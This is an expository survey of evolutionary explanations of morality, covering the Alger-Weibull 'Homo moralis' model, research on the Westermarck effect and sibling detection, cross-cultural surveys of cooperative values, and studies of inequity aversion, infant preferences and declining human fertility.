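Curry argues that people are too quick to conclude that there is more to ethics than evolution, because they usually consider only a few kinds of cooperation. Besides reciprocity and help for relatives, he includes coordination, where everyone gains by acting together, and the peaceful settlement of conflicts. Respect for property, for example, can spare two rivals a fight. Including more kinds of cooperation makes his account more complete but also harder to test, because one could then find an evolutionary benefit for almost any norm.

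FitzPatrick (2017), in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, argues that explaining where a capacity came from is not enough to explain what people now think. We also have to consider their reasons. Suppose a woman sends money to a distant country after a famine because she has concluded that suffering matters just as much when it is far away. An account of how sympathy evolved may explain why suffering moves her at all, but it leaves out the argument that changed her mind. (Whether such reasoning leads to moral truth is a separate question.)

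### The Alger-Weibull model

Most of these explanations concern whether a particular kind of behaviour, such as helping, would spread. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) instead asked which preferences would spread if selection could act on almost any preferences that can be described mathematically.

In their model, individuals meet in pairs, and each chooses a strategy according to its preferences. The choices determine fitness, and fitness determines which preferences become more common. Nobody can see what a partner's preferences are. If w(x, y) is the fitness of an individual who chooses x when its partner chooses y, selection favours individuals who maximise

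U = (1 − k) w(x, y) + k w(x, x)

The first term is the individual's own fitness, given what the partner actually does. The second is the fitness it would have if the partner acted the same way it does. An individual with k = 0 is purely selfish. An individual with k = 1 considers only what would happen if everyone acted as it does, which Alger and Weibull connect with Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on maxims one could will to be universal laws. Values of k between 0 and 1 give a mixture of the two.

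The value of k that selection favours equals the degree to which like meets like, which takes the place of r in Hamilton's rule. This degree is how much more likely an individual of a rare type is to meet its own type than other individuals are to meet that type. In the 2012 working version of the article, Alger and Weibull calculate it for several cases. It is zero if individuals meet at random and one-half for full siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents. If siblings instead learn their preferences, each copying a parent with probability 0.8 and otherwise a random adult, it is half of 0.8 squared, or 0.32. It is three-quarters if a quarter of young men leave their home community and join a hunting team elsewhere, while the rest hunt with men who learned the same values.

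Suppose everyone in a population chooses x, and a few newcomers with different preferences choose z. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability r and an established individual with probability 1 − r, so its average fitness is

(1 − r) w(z, x) + r w(z, z)

The established individuals maximise this if their k equals r, so they have already chosen the strategy that would be best for a newcomer. A newcomer who copies them does as well as they do, and one who behaves differently does worse if there is only one best strategy.

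The result also implies that one person may be more moral in some situations than in others. If people meet like-minded relatives at home and random strangers in the market, selection would favour a high k at home and a low k in the market.

### The same behaviour from different motives

Now apply this to the helping game. Let x be how much an individual helps, from 0 to 1, and y how much its partner helps. Leaving out the offspring that everyone has anyway, the individual's fitness is by − cx. If both did the same, it would be bx − cx. Someone who asks "what if everyone did this?" with weight k therefore maximises

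(1 − k)(by − cx) + k(bx − cx) = (kb − c)x + (1 − k)by

The individual controls only x, so it helps as much as possible if kb is greater than c and not at all if kb is less than c.

Now consider an altruist, who cares about her partner's fitness with weight k. The partner's fitness is bx − cy, so the altruist maximises

(by − cx) + k(bx − cy) = (kb − c)x + (b − kc)y

An altruist and a moralist both help if kb is greater than c. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and a k of one-half, each unit of help has a net value of 0.5 to either of them. The altruist helps because her partner will be better off, while the moralist helps because things would go badly if nobody did. When k equals r, both behave exactly as Hamilton's rule requires, so selection favours neither over the other.

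Altruists and moralists also behave alike in some more complicated games. Alger shows that in the teamwork game described above, a group of identical altruists settles on the same effort as a group of identical moralists with the same k. With a k of one-half, members of both groups choose 4.8, compared with 4 for selfish people.

In other games, altruists and moralists behave differently. Two hunters can each catch a hare alone, which is worth 1, or catch a stag together, which is worth 3 to each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If everyone hunts hares, an altruist will do the same, because by going after a stag she would lose her own hare without helping her partner. But a moralist with a k of one-half values the stag at half of 3, or 1.5, because she also considers what would happen if both hunters went after it, so she goes after the stag. If r is also one-half, moralists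 like her would spread in a population of altruists who hunt hares, since they average 1.5 and the altruists get 1.

Someone who asks "what if everyone did this?" can benefit a partner less than an altruist or even a selfish person would. Alger and Weibull give an example, suggested to them by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, that can be pictured as two people at a camp. If both stay by the fire, each gets one-half. If one fetches water, she gets 1 and the one who stays gets 2. If both go, the fire dies and they get nothing. Suppose a visitor arrives in a country where everyone always stays by the fire. An altruist or a selfish person would fetch the water, getting 1 and leaving her host with 2. A visitor with k = 1 would choose at random, staying 60% of the time, because that gives the best average result if everyone does the same. She would get 0.7 on average and her host 1.1, so both would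 be worse off than if she had been selfish.

Later work on Alger and Weibull's result makes it doubtful that selection generally favours moralists over altruists where the two behave differently. In *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* (2020), Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen gave a counterexample to the main theorem and a way to repair it. In a 2023 sequel, *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, they argue that moralists do not in general beat altruists. Some games that the theorem covers have no stable pair of choices, and the definition then counts moralists as stable by default. One remedy is to let people choose at random. If moralists then imagine everyone taking the same action, altruists can invade. If they imagine everyone using the same odds, altruists cannot invade, but any behaviour that is stable among moralists is also stable among altruists. This last result is consistent with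 the stag example, because altruists can also settle on behaviour that moralists would abandon.

Economists have found similar overlaps between other motives. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) discusses Berge equilibrium, in which people act to make one another as well off as possible, and Kantian equilibrium, in which each person maximises her own payoff assuming that others will act as she does. In symmetric games, efficient Berge equilibria are nearly always Kantian equilibria too. If people interact often enough with others like themselves, selection can produce this cooperation even among those who have never thought about the Golden Rule.

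Selection acts on motives only through what they lead people to do. If two motives led to the same behaviour in the conditions in which people evolved, and took equal resources to maintain, selection could not have favoured one over the other. Sober and Wilson tried to narrow down the possible motives by considering how reliably each would lead a parent to care for a child. A parent who ultimately wants only to feel good will look after a sick child if the child's distress upsets him and he believes that nursing the child will make him feel better. A parent who simply wants the child to be well doesn't need this belief, so she may be more reliable. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a difference in behaviour. If the selfish parent's distress were strong enough, and only the child's recovery relieved it, he would be just as reliable.

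We therefore can't tell what people value from the history of selection alone. Suppose three women each help a brother whenever half the benefit to him exceeds the cost to her. One loves her brother, one thinks about what would happen if all sisters refused, and one would feel guilty if she broke a family custom. Hamilton's rule explains the behaviour of all three equally well. To find out a woman's motive, we would have to see what she does in other situations, such as when the custom changes or when a stranger needs the same help. Experiments can create such situations, and Alger reports that they can distinguish altruistic motives from the kind that Alger and Weibull describe.

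## Evidence on the origins of particular moral intuitions

One can easily imagine how almost any moral intuition could have helped our ancestors reproduce. People might admire courage because brave hunters attracted more mates, but if they admired caution instead, the explanation could be that cautious hunters lived longer. In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained that their colleagues accepted such explanations because they were plausible and, when one failed, simply thought of another. Critics often call these explanations "just-so stories", after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how the leopard got its spots and other animals their features.

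Researchers cannot rerun human evolution, but a hypothesis about why selection favoured a mechanism often implies something they can check about how the mechanism works today, such as which cues it responds to. The check is most informative when they do not already know the result and rival explanations predict a different one. An evolutionary hypothesis gains little support from predicting that parents love their children, because everyone already knew that.

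### Westermarck's hypothesis

The best evidence concerns the intuition that sex between a brother and sister is wrong. Inbreeding lowers fitness because close relatives often carry the same rare harmful genes. Suppose one parent carries a single copy of a gene that causes a disease only in people who have two copies. Each child has a one-half chance of inheriting it, so a brother and sister have a one-quarter chance of both carrying it. If they do, a child they have together has a one-quarter chance of getting two copies, so the overall risk is 1 in 16. If the sister instead has a child with an unrelated man, and one person in a hundred carries the gene, the risk is 1/2 × 1/100 × 1/4, or 1 in 800.

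Our ancestors could not see each other's genes, so a mechanism for avoiding inbreeding had to rely on other cues of kinship. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck suggested that people who live closely together as children feel little sexual attraction to each other as adults. In most families, children grow up with their siblings, so this would usually prevent inbreeding. Sigmund Freud held nearly the opposite view, that children desire their relatives and taboos exist to suppress that desire.

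In most families we can't tell whether people avoid sex with their siblings because they grew up together, know they are related or have learned a taboo. Researchers therefore looked for unrelated children who had grown up together. On many Israeli kibbutzim (collective farming communities), children of about the same age slept, ate and studied together from infancy. Nobody forbade them to marry. Joseph Shepher examined nearly 3,000 marriages among people who had grown up this way and found only 14 between members of the same peer group. None of these couples had spent all of their first six years together.

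Some families in Taiwan used to adopt a small girl and raise her as their son's future wife. Custom required the couple to marry, so a taboo could not explain any reluctance. Arthur Wolf compared these marriages with ones in which husband and wife had grown up apart. According to the summary of this research in *The architecture of human kin detection* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2007), couples who had grown up together had fewer children, and more of them divorced or were unfaithful.

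Both sets of data have other possible explanations. A kibbutz peer group was small, and men often marry women a few years younger, who would have belonged to a different group. A girl whose parents had given her away might resent the marriage whether or not she felt any sexual aversion to her husband. Marriage records also measure desire only indirectly. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai later interviewed 60 people who had grown up on kibbutzim, many said they had been attracted to members of their peer group.

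### How people detect siblings

Lieberman and her colleagues wanted to study desire more directly, and in ordinary families. They reasoned that two signs would have identified siblings fairly reliably among our ancestors. The first was seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. This is very good evidence, but only an older child can have it, because the younger one had not been born when the older one was a newborn. A younger child would have to rely on the second, weaker sign, which was how many years the two had lived together while their parents were looking after them.

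This implies that the number of years two siblings have lived together should affect how the younger feels about the older, but should have little or no effect on the feelings of an older sibling who saw the younger one as a newborn in their mother's care. If helping and sexual aversion both depend on a single unconscious estimate of relatedness, both should show this pattern.

More than 600 people, mostly in their late teens and early twenties, answered questions about their families. The researchers counted a participant as having seen the newborn with their mother if the two siblings had lived together since the younger one's birth and the participant was certain that they had the same biological mother. They then used four measures:

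- how many favours the participant had done for the sibling in the past month, and how willing they would be to give the sibling a kidney (154 people, with 287 siblings between them);
- how disgusting men found the idea of kissing or having sex with a sister (191 men; nearly all the women gave the highest possible rating, so their answers could not reveal any differences);
- where sexual contact with a sibling came in a ranking of eight acts by disgust (243 people with exactly one sibling of the opposite sex);
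- how morally wrong they thought it was for an unnamed brother and sister to have sex or marry, compared with other offences (74 people with exactly one sibling of the opposite sex).

The correlations between these measures and the years spent living together were as follows, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Did not see the newborn with their mother | Saw the newborn with their mother |
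|---|---|---|
| Helping the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral condemnation of sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust (ranking) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust (rating, men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

Both parts of the prediction held. Participants who had seen the newborn were on average at least as helpful and as averse to incest as the others, however long they had lived with the sibling. Participants who hadn't seen the newborn needed about 14 to 18 years together to reach the same level.

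A general difference between close and distant families does not easily explain this pattern, because years spent living with a sibling did not predict how generous participants said they were to people in general. A taboo doesn't explain it well either, since younger and older siblings learn the same taboo.

The researchers could also separate time spent living together from relatedness, because some participants had older step-siblings or adopted siblings. These participants knew they were not related to the sibling, but the longer they had lived together, the more they helped (a correlation of 0.38, from 22 pairs) and the more disgusted the men were at the thought of sex with a sister (0.47, from 16 pairs). The samples are tiny, but the result agrees with the kibbutz and Taiwanese data. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, a study of families that combine children from different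 relationships, also reports that living together influences how siblings get on more than genetic relatedness does.

Conscious beliefs about relatedness had some effect on helping. Younger siblings who believed that an older sibling was more closely related to them helped that sibling more, even after the researchers controlled for the years they had lived together. This may help to explain why people who love an adopted relative sometimes still favour a biological one. Beliefs had no such effect on any of the three measures of aversion to incest. A woman who knows that her adopted brother is unrelated may take this into account when deciding whom to help, but the knowledge does not make him more attractive to her.

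The study relied on participants' reports of their own feelings and childhoods, and the researchers could not assign children to families at random, so some unknown factor closely tied to the two signs might explain the results. It is also unclear whether all the years together count equally. People who lived with a sibling for longer had usually also started younger, so the effects of duration and starting age are hard to separate. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found that among men who had not seen their sister as a newborn, those within about three years of her in age had a stronger aversion to incest. Luo interprets this as support for a sensitive period in early childhood. The aversion would depend on childhood contact whether or not there is such a period.

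### Condemning other people's incest

Lieberman and colleagues' fourth measure is the most relevant one for ethics because it tested moral judgements about strangers, rather than disgust at the thought of sex with one's own sibling. Participants ranked 19 acts by how wrong they were, from child molestation and murder to speeding and smoking marijuana. Those who had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex tended to rank sibling incest as more wrong, unless they had seen the sibling as a newborn. Time spent living with a sibling of the same sex made no difference. The researchers see this as evidence that living together affects these rankings by creating a sexual aversion, and they treat the moral judgement as a by-product of the aversion.

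This evidence is weaker than the rest. The correlation of 0.38 comes from 47 people, and the lack of a correlation for same-sex siblings comes from 30. With so few people, a standard comparison of the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.1, so the difference could easily be chance. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found nearly the reverse among women. Years of living with a sister predicted their disgust and moral judgement, but years of living with a brother did not. That study was also small, and some of its stories were about the participants' own siblings, which may have affected the result.

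A larger study suggests that people treat other people's incest much like their own. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* asked a large sample from the general population which of two cases of inbreeding they would rather avoid. Their choices closely followed the costs to their inclusive fitness, and it mattered little whether they were one of the pair. The study does not settle whether these views come from evolved feelings or from cultural norms, which also tend to be stricter about closer relatives.

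The psychologist Jonathan Haidt devised a case that removes the usual reasons for objecting to incest. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister travelling together during a college holiday, decide one night that it would be interesting to have sex. Julie is taking birth control pills, and Mark uses a condom. They both enjoy it but decide not to do it again. They keep it secret, and it makes them feel closer.

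Most people say at once that this was wrong. When an interviewer asks why, they often mention the danger of inbreeding, and the interviewer reminds them of the contraception. They may then say that Julie and Mark will suffer emotionally, although the story rules this out. In the end, some say they can't explain why but just know it is wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

This is the same kind of test that distinguishes a desire for sex from a desire for descendants. Inbreeding depression, the poorer health of inbred offspring, probably explains why humans have an aversion to incest. But people still condemn Julie and Mark when they know that there will be no offspring, so their intuition is about siblings having sex. However, Edward Royzman and colleagues found that many people who condemned the pair did not believe that the experience would be harmless, and such people do have a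 reason for their verdict.

The evidence that the intuition has an evolved origin comes from the childhood data, where aversion varies among people who presumably all learned the same taboo. Haidt's case does not show where the intuition comes from, because someone who had learned a taboo from her parents might react in the same way.

### Cooperation in 60 societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested Curry's view that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will regard seven kinds of cooperative behaviour as morally good. The researchers looked for these behaviours in anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies. The societies came from a standard sample that covers six regions of the world and is designed to avoid counting closely related cultures as independent evidence.

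The researchers searched an archive of ethnographies for passages about ethics, norms and related subjects, and found 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of them read all the paragraphs and picked out 1,426 that seemed relevant. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded these independently, and the three discussed their differences until they agreed. This produced 962 observations of a society treating one of the seven behaviours as good or bad, and in 961 of them the society treated it as good.

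| Behaviour | Societies where the records describe it as morally good |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Helping family | 47 (78%) |
| Helping one's group | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocating | 43 (72%) |
| Respecting superiors | 35 (58%) |
| Being brave | 32 (53%) |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 (15%) |

The one exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where an anthropologist reported that people admired someone who stole openly, because it took nerve. Seven other passages about Chuuk describe respect for property as good.

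The low figure for fairness is partly due to the coding rules, which covered only cases where dividing something settled or prevented a dispute and excluded praise for sharing in general. The third coder at first included such praise, so the coders' initial agreement on fairness was poor (0.14 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). For all seven behaviours together it was 0.58. Societies with more text in the archive also tended to have more of the seven values on record, which suggests that some values are missing only because the record is incomplete.

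Some of the rules, however, made a positive result more likely. A mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval, even though an English-speaking anthropologist might use these phrases without having asked anyone what they approved of. The study also could not measure how strongly people held a value or which value took priority when two conflicted. The authors had the impression that family came before the group in some societies and after it in others.

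Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies by having a computer count words. They listed words for each of the seven values and the corresponding vices, then added more from colleagues and a database of related words. They removed unsuitable words such as "own", which can refer to property but also occurs in "her own family". They again found most of the seven values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences between regions and between ways of making a living. The results for the original 60 societies broadly agreed with the earlier coding by hand.

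Counting words lets researchers cover many more societies but is a cruder method. A word count measures how often anthropologists write about courage or theft, which may depend on what interests them as well as on what the people they study value. The new survey also uses the same archive as the old one, so any biases in the archive affect both.

Even if every society valued all seven behaviours, this would not show that selection favoured the intuitions behind them. People everywhere might praise those who repay their debts because they have inherited a tendency to feel gratitude, or because each society has discovered for itself that lending soon stops when nobody repays. Curry describes morality as a mixture of biological and cultural solutions, which allows for both explanations. Alfano and colleagues compare moral practices to eating utensils, which take many forms but do the same job.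 Nearly everyone who eats hot soup uses some kind of bowl, and we can explain this without assuming that they inherited a tendency to use one.

Curry and colleagues expect differences between people in each value to be partly heritable. Such a finding would show that genes have some influence, but not that selection favoured the value, since twin studies have found genetic influences even on how much television people watch.

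An evolved intuition need not lead to the same moral rule everywhere. If sexual aversion between siblings depends on growing up together, siblings in societies that separate them early might feel much less of it. Rules about incest could then vary widely between societies even though everyone had inherited the same mechanism.

In a comment published with the 2019 article, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked what would count against the theory. He noted that some utilitarians deny that family ties have special moral weight, and that some anarchists reject deference to superiors. The authors replied that such people are outliers, and that they had looked for whole societies with such views and found none. The reply is reasonable, because a society that condemned people for helping their families would have been a clear counterexample. But the prediction was not very risky, since such a society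 probably wouldn't last long, whatever the origin of its values.

Bloom also objected that people make moral judgements about many things that have nothing to do with cooperation, including what others do with the dead. People who are outraged at a man for having sex with a pig do not think he is a bad cooperator. In another comment, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban point out that many people oppose the sale of kidneys even though it could benefit both buyer and seller. They also describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. Players who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while those who had done less thought an equal split fairer. Approval of "fairness" may be universal partly because people can mean different things by it.

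### Fairness in animals

If other primates also object to unfair treatment, the human sense of fairness may have come from a common ancestor. In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal taught five female capuchin monkeys to hand a token to an experimenter for food. The monkeys normally traded a token for a piece of cucumber. But if a monkey saw her neighbour get a grape for the same token, she was more likely to refuse to trade or to reject the cucumber. Sometimes she threw it at the experimenter. Many people saw this as a protest against unfairness, and Curry and colleagues cite primates' reactions to unequal treatment as evidence for a sense of fairness in animals.

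A simpler explanation is that cucumber may be less appealing once a monkey has seen a grape, whoever gets it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers compare a monkey's behaviour when her neighbour gets the grape with her behaviour when the experimenter only shows it or puts it in an empty cage. In the 2003 experiment, monkeys refused more often when a neighbour got the grape, but later results were mixed. Silberberg and colleagues found no aversion to inequity in seven capuchins, while van Wolkenten and colleagues found it in thirteen.

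Ritov, Völter and colleagues, in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, published in 2024, obtained the original data from 23 such studies and analysed them together. The data covered 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 decisions to accept or refuse food. The main results were:

- When a partner got a better reward, or the same reward for less work, the estimated odds that an animal refused were 29% higher. The uncertainty ranged from 3% lower to 72% higher, so this could be chance.
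- When a better reward was on show, whether or not a partner got it, the odds of refusal were 67% higher (from 11% to 160% higher).
- When a better reward was on show in every case, it made no difference on average whether a partner was treated better. The estimate was almost exactly zero, with a range from 32% lower to 41% higher.

The last comparison is the most important, because it separates a dislike of inequality from disappointment. The average across species is evidence against a widespread aversion to inequity, but it is weaker evidence about capuchins, because this comparison included only 30 of them. Their odds of refusal were 39% higher when a partner got the better food, but the uncertainty ranged from 14% lower to more than double. These experiments therefore provide no good evidence that capuchins dislike inequality, but they don't rule it out. Ritov and colleagues also left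 out studies that used other methods, such as letting animals choose between a fair and an unfair experimenter.

In similar experiments, humans do respond to how others are treated, and not only to their own disappointment. According to Ritov and colleagues, children as young as four have given up rewards to avoid getting less than someone else in every culture that researchers have studied. If other animals don't share this response, it may have evolved after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. That would fit the idea that fairness evolved because it helped people attract partners for cooperation, as hominins came to depend on unrelated partners more than other primates do. But the lack of this response in other animals would also make a cultural explanation more plausible, since a four-year-old has already been told to share for years.

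### Infants and helpers

Experiments with babies can reduce the influence of culture. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants aged six and ten months a puppet show in which a wooden shape with eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. Another shape then pushed it up from below, or a third pushed it back down from above. When offered both, 26 of 28 infants reached for the helper rather than the hinderer. The experiment became the best-known evidence that humans evaluate behaviour towards others before anyone could have taught them to.

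Hamlin's laboratory replicated the result, as did at least one independent group, but several others did not. Researchers from 37 laboratories, including Hamlin, therefore ran the experiment together as part of ManyBabies, a project that repeats influential infant studies on a large scale. *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025) reports the results for 567 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Of those who saw the climber, 49% chose the helper, about what random choice would produce. Of those who saw the shapes push an object without eyes, 56% chose the one that pushed it up, which was also not reliably different from chance.

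The laboratories used video instead of a live puppet show so every infant would see the same thing. Babies may pay less attention to a screen, although Hamlin had earlier found the preference with video. The paper concludes that the preference may be weaker than earlier studies suggested, may develop later or may not exist. Whichever is true, the hill experiment no longer gives much reason to believe that infants prefer helpers before their first birthday.

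Humans may still have an evolved tendency to favour helpful people, because traits that selection has favoured can appear late, as adult teeth and beards do. An early preference would not have proved that selection favoured moral judgement either. A baby could like the helper as it likes a smiling face, without thinking that the hinderer had done wrong.

### How strong the cases are

There is good evidence that natural selection produced the aversion to sex with childhood companions. Inbreeding does large and measurable harm to offspring, and the hypothesis led researchers to find an unexpected difference between older and younger siblings. The aversion also appears between unrelated people who grew up together. The interviews with kibbutz members suggest that it is weaker or less reliable than Westermarck thought, but it can reduce inbreeding without working every time. The tendency to help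 childhood companions has similar support, because it varies with the same two signs of kinship.

These feelings of disgust plausibly lead people to condemn incest between people they don't know. The studies that tested this most directly were small and had conflicting results, so we should be less confident about the moral judgement than about the disgust.

Natural selection could also plausibly have produced gratitude, loyalty and the sense of fairness. These intuitions are widespread, and models show that selection could favour them under realistic conditions, but culture could explain most of the same facts. The case that the sense of fairness evolved would be stronger if researchers found that it responds to a cue predicted by the evolutionary explanation but not by the cultural one, as aversion to incest responds to living with an adopted sibling. The experiments with animals and infants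 seemed to provide a different kind of support, but larger studies have undermined much of it.

Other explanations are still mostly speculative. Curry and colleagues regard bravery as a virtue because displays of strength can settle conflicts without a fight. But any society with enemies also has reason to praise brave soldiers, and the survey results fit both explanations. Curry and colleagues also suggest, in reply to Bloom, that rules about corpses help to protect people from disease. If that were the whole explanation, people would not mind a stranger throwing away their grandmother's ashes, which cannot infect anyone. Perhaps a mechanism for avoiding corpses also responds to ashes, or respect for the dead holds families together. Gould and Lewontin's complaint applies to these answers unless someone says in advance which is right and what else it predicts.

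## How far human behaviour departs from fitness

As countries have grown richer, people have had fewer children. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* (Henneberg and Rühli, 2026) reports that women in one rural Catholic community in nineteenth-century Poland had about six children each. More than half of the world's countries now have too few births to replace their populations.

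*Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) describes two main waves of falling birth rates. In most of Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, birth rates began to fall noticeably between 1880 and 1920, although France's decline started decades earlier. Most countries in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East followed between 1965 and 1985. Death rates usually fell before birth rates, and demographers call the two declines together the demographic transition.

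In many pre-industrial societies, richer men had more children than poorer ones. In modern societies this pattern is weaker or even reversed, which is puzzling from an evolutionary point of view because richer parents could afford to raise more children.

Selection depends on fitness relative to rivals, so low birth rates alone do not show that people have low fitness. We also need to know whether people with small families leave fewer descendants in the long run than people with large families in the same society.

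### Could fewer children mean more descendants?

The ornithologist David Lack argued that the number of eggs a bird lays matches the largest number of young it can feed. He tested this by moving newly hatched chicks between nests, expecting broods of the original size to produce the most survivors. Some experiments of this kind have supported his prediction, while in others enlarged broods produced more survivors. This happened in kestrels, but the parents of enlarged broods were less likely to live to breed again.

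The same trade-off could apply to people. Suppose that if a couple has n children, each child has 3 − 0.3n children of their own, because a larger family has less food and land for each child. The couple will then have n × (3 − 0.3n) grandchildren. Two children lead to 4.8 grandchildren, five to 7.5, and eight to 4.8 again, so a couple with eight children would have had more grandchildren if they had stopped at five.

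There is little evidence that people in traditional societies limited their families for this reason. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, 2016) reviews studies of farming communities in which children from large families were more likely to die. In all but one of these studies, parents who had more births still ended up with more surviving children. The comparison is imperfect because wealthy parents can afford both more children and better care, which would hide a trade-off between the number of children and their survival. Parents may also have another baby because one has died, which would make large families look more dangerous than they are.

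Siblings compete where families pass on land or livestock. In rural Ethiopia, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children if their families had inherited their land, but the number of siblings made little difference where the government had redistributed it. Parents in societies with inherited wealth have usually responded to this competition by favouring some heirs over others rather than by having fewer children.

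### Two explanations of small families

Kaplan and colleagues think that small families are a side effect of mechanisms that used to raise fitness. Among foragers, wealth mostly took the form of food. A well-fed mother conceives sooner, so extra food led to extra children without any planning. Money does not affect ovulation this way. But parents still respond to signs that skills are valuable, and in a modern economy they can spend almost without limit on education. They therefore have fewer children and invest more in each.

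A simpler explanation is that contraception separated sex from reproduction before selection could adapt people to the change. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* classes both as explanations in which low fertility is not adaptive. Contraception clearly contributed, but birth rates fell across Europe long before the pill, so many couples must already have wanted smaller families.

Other researchers have argued that small families do raise fitness, but in later generations. A couple with two children can give each a better education and a larger inheritance. If those advantages persist, their grandchildren and great-grandchildren may find it easier to marry and raise families. But the advantages would need to be large. If a couple has two children instead of four, each of the two must eventually leave twice as many descendants as each of the four would have for the smaller family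 to match the larger one.

### Tests in New Mexico and Sweden

In 1995 Kaplan and his colleagues tested whether men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, who had fewer children ended up with more grandchildren. Children from smaller families got more education and earned more, but they did not have more children of their own, so men who had more children had more grandchildren. The study did not rule out benefits of a small family that take longer to appear, and its sample was not representative of the general population.

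Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) followed Swedish families for much longer in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They used records of 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929 and traced their descendants to the end of 2009, by which time some of the original group had great-great-grandchildren.

Growing up in a small family brought social advantages. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher, and incomes about a fifth of a standard deviation higher, than people from families with seven or more. These figures allow for differences in the parents' social position and several other factors. Some of the advantage lasted two more generations, but it faded. Family size explained an additional 2.0% of the variation in education among the people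 born in 1915–1929, and only 0.3% among their grandchildren. The benefits were greatest in families that were already well off.

These advantages did not lead to more descendants. People from small families were more likely to survive childhood, but the researchers found no benefit for survival, marriage or number of children in later generations.

They also estimated each person's long-term fitness to compare it with the number of children that person had. For every living descendant, they calculated how many more children the descendant could expect to have, given age, sex and family size so far. They multiplied this number by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, which is one-half for a child, one-quarter for a grandchild and so on, and added up the results. For example, a grandchild who could expect 1.6 more children would add 0.4 to the total, and a great-grandchild with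 the same prospects would add 0.2.

This estimate rose in nearly a straight line with the number of children, even among people with the largest families, and it did so for people from both richer and poorer backgrounds. If small families increased fitness in the long run, the estimate should have peaked at some moderate number of children. The average person in the study had 1.7 children, far below the number that would have maximised fitness.

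The number of children a person had also correlated well with the long-term estimate (0.84), and the number of grandchildren correlated even better (0.97). The number of great-grandchildren was a less reliable guide (0.73), because many had not yet been born and families that had children young were further ahead. Having children young does not necessarily lead to more descendants in the end, because in a population that is failing to replace itself, a family line with shorter generations may die out sooner.

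The study has limits. People who had many children may have been healthier or more happily married than others, which could also have helped their descendants. The study covers only one part of a country with an unusually strong welfare state. It also counts only direct descendants, whereas inclusive fitness includes help given to other relatives. A woman who had one child fewer would have the same inclusive fitness if the time she saved allowed her brothers and sisters to raise two more children between them. But the siblings of people with few children probably had small families too, so few people are likely to have made up the difference this way.

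Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder conclude that modern families are much smaller than any model of fitness maximisation would predict. Most behavioural ecologists had already assumed something like this. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* suggests that this assumption may partly explain why they studied industrial societies less than small-scale ones.

Only part of the shortfall reflects what people want. Kaplan and colleagues point out that many people, especially the more educated, put off having children until they are less able to conceive, and so have fewer than they would like. Contraception prevents most of the unplanned births that used to offset this. If every woman wanted two children but one in five had only one, the average would be 1.8.

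### Is selection now favouring people who want children?

For most of human history, people who enjoyed sex were likely to have children whether or not they wanted them. Now that contraception is reliable, people who want children should have more of them than people who only want sex. If the desire for children is partly heritable, selection should strengthen it and birth rates should eventually recover.

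The economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page tried to calculate how quickly this could happen. As Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* explains, they used a formula that animal breeders use to predict how much a trait will change in one generation:

change = heritability × selection differential

Heritability here is the share of the variation in family size due to the additive effects of genes. Estimates from twin and DNA studies range from 0.2 to 0.4, and Collins and Page used 0.3. The selection differential is the difference between the average number of children per adult and the average size of the families that children grow up in.

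Suppose four women have 0, 1, 2 and 3 children, an average of 1.5. Three of the six children come from the family of three, two from the family of two, and one from the family of one, so the average child grows up in a family of about 2.33 children. The selection differential is the difference between these averages, 0.83, and multiplying it by 0.3 gives 0.25. If nothing else changed, the next generation would have 1.75 children on average.

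When Collins and Page included the heritability of fertility in population forecasts, they projected that Europe would have about 800 million people in 2100, compared with 660 million in a forecast that ignores heritability. Including it added 150 million to the forecast for North America.

The forecast depends on other things staying the same, and they can change quickly. During the demographic transition, birth rates in some countries fell by half or more within a few generations, far faster than selection could have reduced them. Another social change of that size could easily outweigh an increase of a quarter of a child per generation.

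Henneberg and Rühli take nearly the opposite view. They argue that birth control has reduced the heritability of family size almost to zero, because most couples now have one or two children whatever their biological capacity. They think selection no longer removes mutations that make conception harder, and that fertility treatment helps pass them on. In their rough model, genetic infertility reaches 100% by about 2300. But this result depends on assumed numbers of genes and mutation rates, and they admit that the evidence of a decline so far is equivocal.

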